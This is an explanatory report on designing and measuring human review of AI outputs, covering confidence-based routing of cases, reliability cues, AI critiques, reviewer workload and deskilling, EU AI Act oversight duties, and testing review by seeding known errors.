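Ranking outputs by confidence doesn't tell an organisation how many of them to send to a person. To find the cut-off, three economists compared how often people and an AI are right at each level of the AI's confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used fact-checking as their test case. If the AI gives a statement probability x of being true, and x matches how often such statements really are true, then following the AI gives the right answer this often:

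accuracy of the AI = whichever is larger, x or 1 − x

V(x) is how often people are right after seeing the same probability. The person should make the decision when V(x) is higher than the AI's accuracy, and the AI should make it when V(x) is lower. Agarwal and colleagues call V(x) a "sufficient statistic" because it is all a designer needs to know about the people. It includes the effects of their knowledge, effort and biases, so the designer doesn't need to measure each one.

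They estimated V(x) by having 1,501 people judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database built on Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability for each statement, could search the web, and earned a bonus for right answers. The estimates at three points show how the rule works:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy, V(x) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
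| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The cut-offs were at 33% and 69%. Between them, people did better than the AI, and outside them they would have done better to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues then tested five designs on a new group, with 80,000 judgements in total. The table adds the AI's accuracy on its own:

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case, without AI | 68.9% |
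| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The best design was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help, and took less than half as much of their time per statement. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, because the AI's probability gives reviewers little information when the AI is uncertain.

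People were less accurate than the AI when it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI's probability correctly would add only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, but this had little effect on accuracy. Trained reviewers may behave differently, since the radiologists in Agarwal's earlier study underweighted the AI without being overconfident in themselves.

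The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or how the designer selected the cases. That can't be exactly true, because statements that are clear to the AI also seem to be slightly easier for people. But the predictions from the first group came within 1.6 points of the results for all five designs. An organisation that knows which of its past decisions were right could therefore use its records of them to compare designs before trying them.

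In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation of the best way to divide cases between people and AI, this time using GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best division would send 13.9% of cases to people and raise accuracy to 86.7%. If people decided every case with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol is probably more accurate than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

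These results come from amateurs checking facts, with every mistake counted equally. If releasing a false statement did more harm than blocking a true one, the cut-offs would change. In organisations where a person must make every decision, showing the AI's probability is worthwhile, since it raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%.

### What the reviewer sees

Even a reviewer who sees every output can benefit from a signal about which ones to distrust. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

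The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and saw an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light beside each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

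The 7.6-point effect is an average over cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the cues helped physicians reject errors, accept good recommendations, or both. If the whole effect came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points in those cases. In an earlier trial by the same research group, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points on average, so the cues may have recovered about half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

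Planted errors may also make the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. There is little reason to expect another model to make the same mistake that a researcher inserted. But models often share each other's mistakes, as described earlier, so a real error by ChatGPT would be more likely to get a green light. A physician who had learned to trust the light might then check that recommendation less carefully.

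Source links let the reviewer check claims against the source. In the lease example, a link to the notice clause would let her spot a false notice period in seconds. Links would not help her notice that the AI had left out a penalty clause, because there would be no claim about it to link.

Links to sources help only if reviewers open them. Every participant in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had a link to a web search on the statement's subject, and the first group clicked it for 36% of statements. In the second group, seeing the AI's probability reduced clicks by about 5 percentage points overall, and by 8 points when the AI gave a statement more than a 75% chance of being true. People therefore checked less when the AI seemed sure, which is also when routing by confidence offers no protection. Because everyone had the link, the results don't show how many more errors people find with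 one. Showing the relevant passage beside the answer might help more, because reviewers wouldn't have to click anything.

Reviewers can also be given an AI-written critique that lists possible mistakes. The best evidence on the quality of such critiques comes from reviews of scientific papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human review scored 48.2%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes the scientists' comments, one of which called an AI criticism "a good point that was missed by the human reviewers". But GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct. Reviews by different AI models also overlapped much more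 than reviews by different people, so a second AI critique may add little to the first.

False problems can be a much heavier burden when a paper has only one or two real errors. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* also describes a 2025 test on 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had confirmed. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of the problems a model reported were among the 91. A model that matched both best figures would find about 19 of the errors and report almost 300 other problems. Some of those might be real errors that nobody had recorded, but a reviewer would still have to check each one. Newer models probably do better.

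Those studies evaluated the critiques, not the work of people using them. A critique could make reviewers miss more if they checked only the points it listed. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) found signs of this in a small feasibility study, where a detailed AI critique covered a lot of evidence but influenced which issues the human supervisors looked at. One way to limit this effect is to have reviewers write down their own concerns before they open the critique.

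A better display can help reviewers without adding any criticism. *ExCritique* (2026) presents many AI-written explanations visually, along with automatic quality scores. In a short, timed task, people found a larger number of problematic explanations with it than with a simpler tool.

### When the AI's answer appears

A designer can also hold back the AI's answer until the reviewer has given her own. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

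Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did. However, people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. Cognitive forcing mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, so the reviewers who most need help may improve less.

Later results on judging first are mixed. It did not help in the heart-sound trial described earlier, but Columbia University's account of clinicians suggests that it can.

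The results may conflict because judging first protects only reviewers who can reach a sound view alone and are willing to keep it. Many of the heart-sound participants gave up right answers when the AI disagreed. Agarwal and colleagues' participants, by contrast, already relied too much on their own information, and committing to an answer first might have made them even less willing to change it. Judging first therefore seems most promising for skilled reviewers who tend to defer too much to the AI.

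Having the reviewer do the whole task before she sees any help from the AI also takes time. That may be acceptable for a diagnosis from a single scan, but for a 40-page report it would remove most of the reason for using AI.

### What it takes to accept or reject

On most screens, accepting an answer takes one click and rejecting it takes more work. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures, both correct and incorrect. A designer could even out the effort by making accepting an answer take some work too. For example, a reviewer of the lease answer might have to enter the number of the clause that supports the date before approving it. This would slow her down on every right answer, so it makes most sense for outputs that routing has already marked as risky.

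Another option is to ask the reviewer how likely the answer is to be right and use a formula to combine that estimate with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that such a formula would have been right on 75.3% of statements, compared with 73.3% when people saw the AI's probability and made the decision themselves. Letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high did almost as well as the formula, at 74.9%, so the formula would mainly suit an organisation that wants a human judgement on every case. Reviewers might also exaggerate their estimates if they knew that a formula would reduce their effect.

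### One reviewer or two

If one reviewer catches 70% of errors, a second who works independently should catch 70% of the rest, bringing the total to 91%. But the second reviewer also raises false alarms. The table uses the same 1,000 outputs with 50 errors and the same rates for each reviewer, and assumes that either reviewer can change an answer.

| Who checks what | Checks | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers left |
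|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all 1,000 | 1,000 | 35.0 | 14.3 | 29.3 |
| Two reviewers, all 1,000 | 2,000 | 45.5 | 28.1 | 32.6 |
| One reviewer, least confident 200 | 200 | 21.0 | 2.6 | 31.6 |
| Two reviewers, least confident 200 | 400 | 27.3 | 5.0 | 27.7 |

When two people review all 1,000 outputs, the second introduces more errors than they fix, because right answers far outnumber the errors left after the first review. A second reviewer helps when both check only the 200 riskiest outputs. This leaves fewer wrong answers than having one person check all 1,000, and it takes 400 checks instead of 1,000.

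The second reviewer could instead check the next 200 outputs. Reviewing the first 200 again fixes about six more errors. A single review of the next 200 would fix as many only if they contained about nine of the 20 remaining errors. That is possible if the confidence scores rank errors well, but unlikely if those 20 are spread evenly.

If two reviewers like those in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed errors independently, adding the second would raise the catch rate from 82% to about 97% for slips in numbers, but only from 31% to 52% for figures that broke the reporting rules. Real reviewers are less independent than this, so the gains would probably be smaller. A second reviewer with different knowledge would help more than one with the same gaps. The two should also work without seeing each other's decisions, since otherwise the second may just agree with the first.

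How reviewers resolve disagreements matters as much as the number of reviewers. If the two reviewers had to consult a reliable source whenever they disagreed, they would change far fewer right answers to wrong ones, and double review of all 1,000 outputs could become worthwhile again.

### The choices compared

| Design choice | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send the least confident outputs to a person | Depends on the model and subject, with AUROC from about 0.5 to above 0.9 | Nobody sees confident errors |
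| Let the AI decide confident cases and people decide the rest | 74.9% accuracy, against 72.3% when people decided every case with AI help (Agarwal and colleagues) | Needs past cases with known answers, and nobody checks the AI's share |
| Show a reliability rating for each answer | Scores 7.6 points higher in one trial (Qazi and colleagues) | Other models must rate each answer, and may approve errors they share |
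| Link to sources | People clicked a search link for about a third of statements, with no test of its effect on errors caught | Time to open and read the source |
| Add an AI critique | Finds some problems that people miss, but also reports many false ones | Time spent on false problems, and less attention to anything not listed |
| Have the reviewer judge first | Less reliance on wrong advice in 2021, no benefit in the heart-sound trial | The reviewer does the whole task herself, and may dislike it |
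| Make accepting take as much effort as rejecting | Indirect: people flagged less when flagging took more work | Slower approval of right answers |
| Use two independent reviewers | By calculation, raises a 70% catch rate to at most 91% | Twice the checks and almost twice the false alarms |

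## Who should do the checking, and how much can one person check?

Suppose a model produces 2,000 outputs a day and a person needs six minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 200 hours a day, or about 29 reviewers working seven hours each. At one minute per check, five reviewers are enough.

If the number of outputs grows and the number of reviewers doesn't, they must either spend less time on each output or leave some unread. For 29 reviewers, the choice looks like this:

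| Outputs a day | Minutes per output if they read everything | Share they can read at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6.1 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 3.0 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 12,000 | 1.0 | 17% |

Whether to check every output quickly or half of them carefully depends on how much reviewers miss when they hurry. If a six-minute check catches 70% of errors, checking a random half of 4,000 outputs catches about 35% of all the errors. Checking all 4,000 for three minutes each takes the same total time and is better only if the shorter check catches more than 35%. If reviewers instead use the longer check on the outputs the model is least confident about, the shorter check has to catch an even larger share to be better.

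The kind of error matters too. In the lease example, three minutes is enough to spot the wrong date, but probably not to find the missing penalty clause.

These figures also hold only if reviewers are as alert in the seventh hour as in the first. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They recommend compulsory breaks and shared shifts, so an organisation needs more reviewers than the simple calculation gives.

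### What happened when a company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests (proposed code changes sent for review) a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

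The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with, and the typical change was also longer (61 lines, up from 35). Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
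| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. At the rates in the table, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The average reviewer seems to have done about as much detailed review as before, while most of the extra changes got a silent approval or only an automated check. A reviewer who approved a change silently may still have read the code and found nothing wrong.

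The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because developers would probably have undone more changes if many more had been seriously broken.

But a revert happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers submitted an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, even though the share of changes reverted fell. Neither measure covers security incidents or code that will be hard to maintain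 in a few years.

The revert rate also can't show how much the lost human review was worth. It might have stayed flat because human reviewers had been catching few serious faults, because the automated reviewers caught the faults that humans would have caught, or because the faults haven't surfaced yet. To find out which, the company would have had to send similar changes through different kinds of review and compare the results.

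### When checking is cheap

*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how VG, Norway's largest newspaper, uses AI on about 200 articles a day, with a person checking the result each time. A model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each new article. A second model checks the suggestions, and in October it rejected about one in six attempts across the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

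Each journalist checks the suggestions for her own articles, so how much she checks depends on how much she writes, and no single person has to check 200 articles. At the software company, by contrast, AI let each developer produce more work for somebody else to review.

Trattner argues that checking is quick for whoever did the original work. His main example is the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende, where AI writes a short version of each finished story. The newspaper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold, estimates that the reporter takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check it, and an editor spends another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. Vold thinks about one in ten summaries needs a correction, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses the most important point.

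This is plausible for a summary. A reporter who has just written about a kitchen fire can see at once if the summary puts it in the garage. She should also be good at noticing omissions, because she knows what the story was about.

However, the times are one editor's estimates, and the saving may be small. At the slow end, the reporter and editor together spend about four minutes on a text that the reporter could have written in three to five. An editor would probably also look at a text the reporter wrote, so it may be fairer to compare only the reporter's time. Trattner has a stake in the subject, since Bergens Tidende and VG's owner help fund his research centre.

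A reporter also checks the summary against what she believes, so she will approve one that repeats her own mistake. And she may want to approve it quickly and move on. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an AI should not benefit when its output is approved. At Bergens Tidende, the editor's second look helps with both problems.

The biggest limit on Trattner's argument is that checking takes little effort only because someone has already done the reporting. Bergens Tidende does not currently let AI write its reporters' stories. If it did, the person checking a story might have to call the fire service to find out where the fire started. The argument therefore supports using AI to shorten or label work people have already done, but it doesn't show that checking takes little effort when AI does the work in their place.

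Workplace surveys suggest that checking takes more time when it falls to someone else. Trattner cites a survey of 1,150 US employees who reported that it took almost two hours to deal with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of software developers, 84.3% of frequent AI users said that AI had not reduced the time they spent on code review. One participant complained that AI saves time for the people who produce content with it, while their coworkers spend more time correcting it. These are people's own impressions, but they suggest an incentive problem. Someone who saves an hour by sending a colleague an unchecked draft has little reason to stop, even if the colleague loses two hours. Making the sender check the draft first would shift some of the work back to her, though she may not know enough to find every mistake.

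### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs knowledge of the subject, access to the source material, enough time, and the authority to stop the output. Knowledge helps her notice that something is wrong, as Song and colleagues' radiology study and Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment suggest. But even an expert in tenancy law can't tell whether the notice period is 60 or 90 days without the lease.

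The software company is a documented case of too little time for review. Before the surge, nine out of ten pull requests that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through this kind of review, not by reviewing them faster.

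A reviewer under that pressure may also hand the work to another AI. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a news report about contractors who grade ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. Several lost their jobs for using AI to do it. McClune blames the volume of work, although the report doesn't establish why they did it. An organisation in that position would believe it had human review when it had a second model, which might share the first one's mistakes.

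Reviewers need formal authority to stop errors and incentives that don't discourage them from using it. A reviewer who can only send comments to a manager can't stop a bad letter if the manager doesn't read the comments in time. One who can stop the letter may still hesitate if her employer measures her by the number of letters she approves, since stopping the most errors could make her look the least productive. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend replacing targets that reward volume with rewards for careful oversight.

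### Does relying on AI wear away the skill to check it?

Even a well-chosen reviewer may get worse at the job over time, a concern Mitchell and colleagues sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A lawyer who used to draft letters and now only approves them gets less practice at finding evidence and weighing alternatives. A new lawyer who has only approved drafts may never learn to write a good one. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the practice people need for the rare occasions when it fails.

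The most direct measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several medical centres. After the centres introduced AI that helps find adenomas, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before.

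That is a large drop, but the study was observational. The patients examined without AI may have differed before and after its introduction, or the doctors may have made less effort without losing any skill. The study also measured how well doctors found adenomas on their own, not how well they corrected the AI. Still, a doctor who misses more adenomas when working alone would probably also miss more of those that the AI misses.

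Survey evidence is weaker. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews studies that link heavier AI use to poorer critical thinking, but notes that measuring people only once can't establish a decline. People who find a task difficult may simply use AI more.

The effect also seems to depend on how people use AI. In an experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), some learners received feedback meant to help them think about which work to hand over to an AI assistant. On a later test without AI, they performed about as well as people who had never had the assistant, so the feedback may have prevented a loss of skill.

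Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow and authorise. This difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but not why the user's skills should decline. The colonoscopy study answers the objection better, despite its limits.

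Past experience may not keep a reviewer skilled for long. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted manual landing performance better than total flying experience did. US rules already require recent practice in some jobs. To fly a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type in the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty.

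Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people who oversee AI regularly do the underlying task without it. If each of the 29 reviewers did this for an hour a week, it would take 29 of their combined 1,015 working hours, or just under 3%. Whether that is enough would depend on the task, and the organisation would have to test its reviewers' unaided work to find out.

An organisation may be least willing to pay for this practice when its software works best. Gan and Gan show why with a mathematical model of an organisation that uses people and an automated checker together, and chooses how much practice to pay for. The figures come from the model, not from a real organisation:

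| | Less informative checker | More informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

With the better checker, extra human skill prevents so few errors that the organisation stops paying for routine practice, and little skill is left when the checker fails. The better checker may still be cheaper over time if failures are rare and the organisation can tolerate the errors they let through.

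Retraining after a failure takes time, so reviewers also need to start with more skill than the minimum. Suppose they lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes effect only in the fourth month. After three months of losses, they will have 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of their original skill. To avoid falling below the minimum, they have to start about 37% above it (1 ÷ 0.73 = 1.37).

### What EU law requires

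The EU's AI Act turns some of these needs into legal duties, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and some safety components in regulated products. A system that summarizes news stories would not normally count.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the overseer can interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system, according to the text published by the European Commission. The design must also help her stay aware of automation bias. That awareness may not help much, though, since research that Gan and Gan cite found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias.

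Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must:

- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
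- tell people when a system in one of the listed high-risk uses makes, or helps to make, decisions about them

These requirements match most of what a reviewer needs, but Article 26 sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. Gan and Gan also note that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should keep their skills once AI does the routine work. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Even if a chart identifies the person responsible for 2,000 decisions a day, it doesn't show whether she has time to read them.

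Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay is partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

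Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers more than high-risk AI. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

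Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank could avoid it by having an employee approve every refusal without reading it, if that counted as human involvement. European data protection authorities have therefore said in guidance that the involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

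### Can a duty to review do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't provide the oversight most of them call for. He argued that requiring it anyway creates a false sense of security, which can make flawed systems seem acceptable. For example, a benefits agency that would never let an unreliable model cut payments by itself might adopt the model because an official signs each decision. When the model makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

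Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then get to review the plan before the agency could go ahead. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* shares part of his concern, saying that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

The evidence on catch rates supports Green's first claim more for some tasks than for others. Reviewers can be good at finding a miscopied number, but they often follow a wrong diagnosis. His second claim, that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt bad systems, is harder to test because it requires knowing which systems an agency would have rejected without the rules.

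There is also a case for keeping the rules requiring human review. Tests before a system's release can't cover every situation, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, so a person may notice a problem nobody anticipated. Someone with unusual circumstances also needs a person she can explain them to. If the law doesn't require review, an organisation under pressure can cut it without having to justify the decision. Removing the requirement would not fix a flawed system, and if the agency kept using that system, even the errors that reviewers do catch would get through.

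These arguments are mostly compatible with Green's. He objects to treating the presence of a reviewer as evidence that a system is safe, and a law could require both a reviewer and proof that she makes a difference. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent reviewers but not to measure how many errors they catch.

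## How can an organisation show that its review works?

An organisation can show that its review works by testing reviewers on known errors and by counting the errors that still get through. Override rates, signatures and staff surveys are easier to collect, but they can look the same whether reviewers catch most errors or very few.

### Why common indicators mislead

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 AI-drafted letters and change 20 of them. In both offices, 16 of the changes correct an error and 4 make a correct letter wrong.

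| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Letters the AI got wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 16 | 16 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 16% |
| Wrong letters sent | 8 | 88 |

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, doesn't by itself show whether review works. A low rate, such as 2%, may mean that the model is good or that reviewers are inattentive. A high rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers who distrust the AI may be changing correct answers. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, since it may mean that the model, the work or the reviewers have changed.

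A signed approval shows only that someone approved the output. The silent approvals at the software company that He and colleagues studied could have followed a careful reading or none at all. Time records help a little more because they can rule out a careful reading, for example when a reviewer approves a twelve-page lease after four seconds. But having the lease open for ten minutes doesn't prove that the reviewer read it carefully, since they may have spent most of that time doing something else.

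### Planting known errors

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' catch rate directly by seeding errors. It takes some correct outputs, puts a mistake in each, mixes them into the ordinary work and counts how many of the mistakes the reviewers find and correct. It has to keep a list of the altered outputs so that it can stop any uncorrected ones from reaching a customer.

If reviewers find 40 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%. With so few errors, luck has a large effect, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Finding 160 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 74% and 85%. If an office's reviewers found 40 of 50 in one quarter and 34 of 50 in the next, it could not be sure that they had got worse.

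A reviewer who rejected every output would find all 50 errors, so the organisation also has to measure how often reviewers reject outputs that experts have confirmed are right.

Results from seeded errors apply to real errors only if the two are about equally hard to spot. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of slips in a number but only 31% of figures that broke the reporting rules. At those rates, the same people would score 72% on a test with 40 slips and 10 broken rules, but 41% if those counts were swapped. An organisation should therefore record results separately for each type of error and weight them by how often its model makes each type.

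The model's own past mistakes are the most realistic material for testing a review. But an organisation knows only about the mistakes somebody found, so its collection will contain too few that are hard to notice. An expert can add some of these, for example by deleting the sentence about the penalty clause from a correct answer about a lease.

Seeding also makes errors more common than usual, which can change how well people search for them. If a model gets 10 of 1,000 letters wrong in a week, adding 50 seeded errors that week raises the share of wrong letters from 1% to almost 6%. The people labelling images in the experiment described earlier missed fewer targets when targets were common, so a test like this would probably overstate the usual catch rate. Spreading the 50 errors over ten weeks, at five a week, would raise the share to only about 1.5%.

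Airport security has used this method for more than twenty years, under the name threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to flag the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial. Supervisors can track the detection rate over time, and screeners practise finding objects they might otherwise never see at work.

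The false images also give screeners a reason to keep searching, so they affect performance as well as measure it. Planted mistakes would do the same for reviewers who know that some of their letters contain them. That is a good reason to tell reviewers, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the organisation kept planting mistakes. The organisation would also need a steady supply of new mistakes, because reviewers could learn to recognise old ones.

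### Estimating how many errors nobody found

An organisation can have two reviewers check the same outputs independently, then estimate the total number of errors from how many of the model's real errors both reviewers found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 of the errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 60%. If she finds 60% of all errors, her 24 must be 60% of the total, which is therefore 40. In general:

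estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) ÷ errors found by both = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

If two reviewers check the same outputs separately, and one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 (30 × 24 ÷ 18). Together they found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain. Chance alone could put the true total as high as about 45. Someone has to remove false alarms from both lists before doing the calculation.

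The method assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first one missed as an error the first one found. That is rarely true, because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose the outputs contain 60 errors, and 20 of them involve a rule that neither reviewer knows. Of the other 40, the first reviewer finds 75% and the second finds 60%. On average they would find 30 and 24, with 18 in common, as before. The estimate would still be 40, so the pair would seem to have found 90% of the errors when they had found only 60%.

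No one could tell from the counts that the other 20 errors exist, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate will be even lower if the reviewers discuss their work, because they will agree more often. But it can be too high if they divide the work, with one checking the figures and the other checking the law, because few errors will then be on both lists.

### Comparing outputs with and without review

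The strongest test is to assign outputs at random to review or no review. Experts who don't know which outputs were reviewed then judge whether each one is right. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from the review, and the comparison includes correct answers that reviewers made wrong as well as errors they missed.

If review lowered the error rate from 5% to 3.4%, as in the first section's example, such a test would need about 2,600 outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The organisation could use fewer outputs if it kept the AI's original version of each reviewed output and had the experts judge both versions. But only one version can go to the customer, so a comparison of complaints or appeals still needs two groups.

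If releasing outputs without review would be dangerous, an organisation can run the test on old cases or compare its full review with a lighter one.

### A trial with unemployment claims

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment claims, in Colorado. When it is unclear why someone left a job, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions to the claimant or the employer. The Stanford team built an AI tool that suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to.

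Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and produced 788 drafts. Six senior managers and members of the agency's quality team then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing how each was written.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance, and the blind comparisons showed no clear difference in quality. On complex claims, adjudicators spent as much time editing the AI's draft as it saved them.

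Comparing the AI with the agency's past work would also have been misleading. In 54% of comparisons, the quality team preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent, and in 31% it preferred the original questions. But adjudicators who worked without the tool during the trial also did better than the original questions, by 56% to 26%. They may have been more skilled than their colleagues, they had no backlog to clear, and they knew they were in a study.

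The trial compared adjudicators working with AI to adjudicators working alone. It doesn't give a catch rate, because the researchers planted no errors. Another of their comparisons comes closer to a test of review, and in it the quality team strongly preferred drafts that an adjudicator had edited to drafts straight from the model. So the adjudicators improved the AI's drafts, but the edited drafts were no better than what they wrote without AI.

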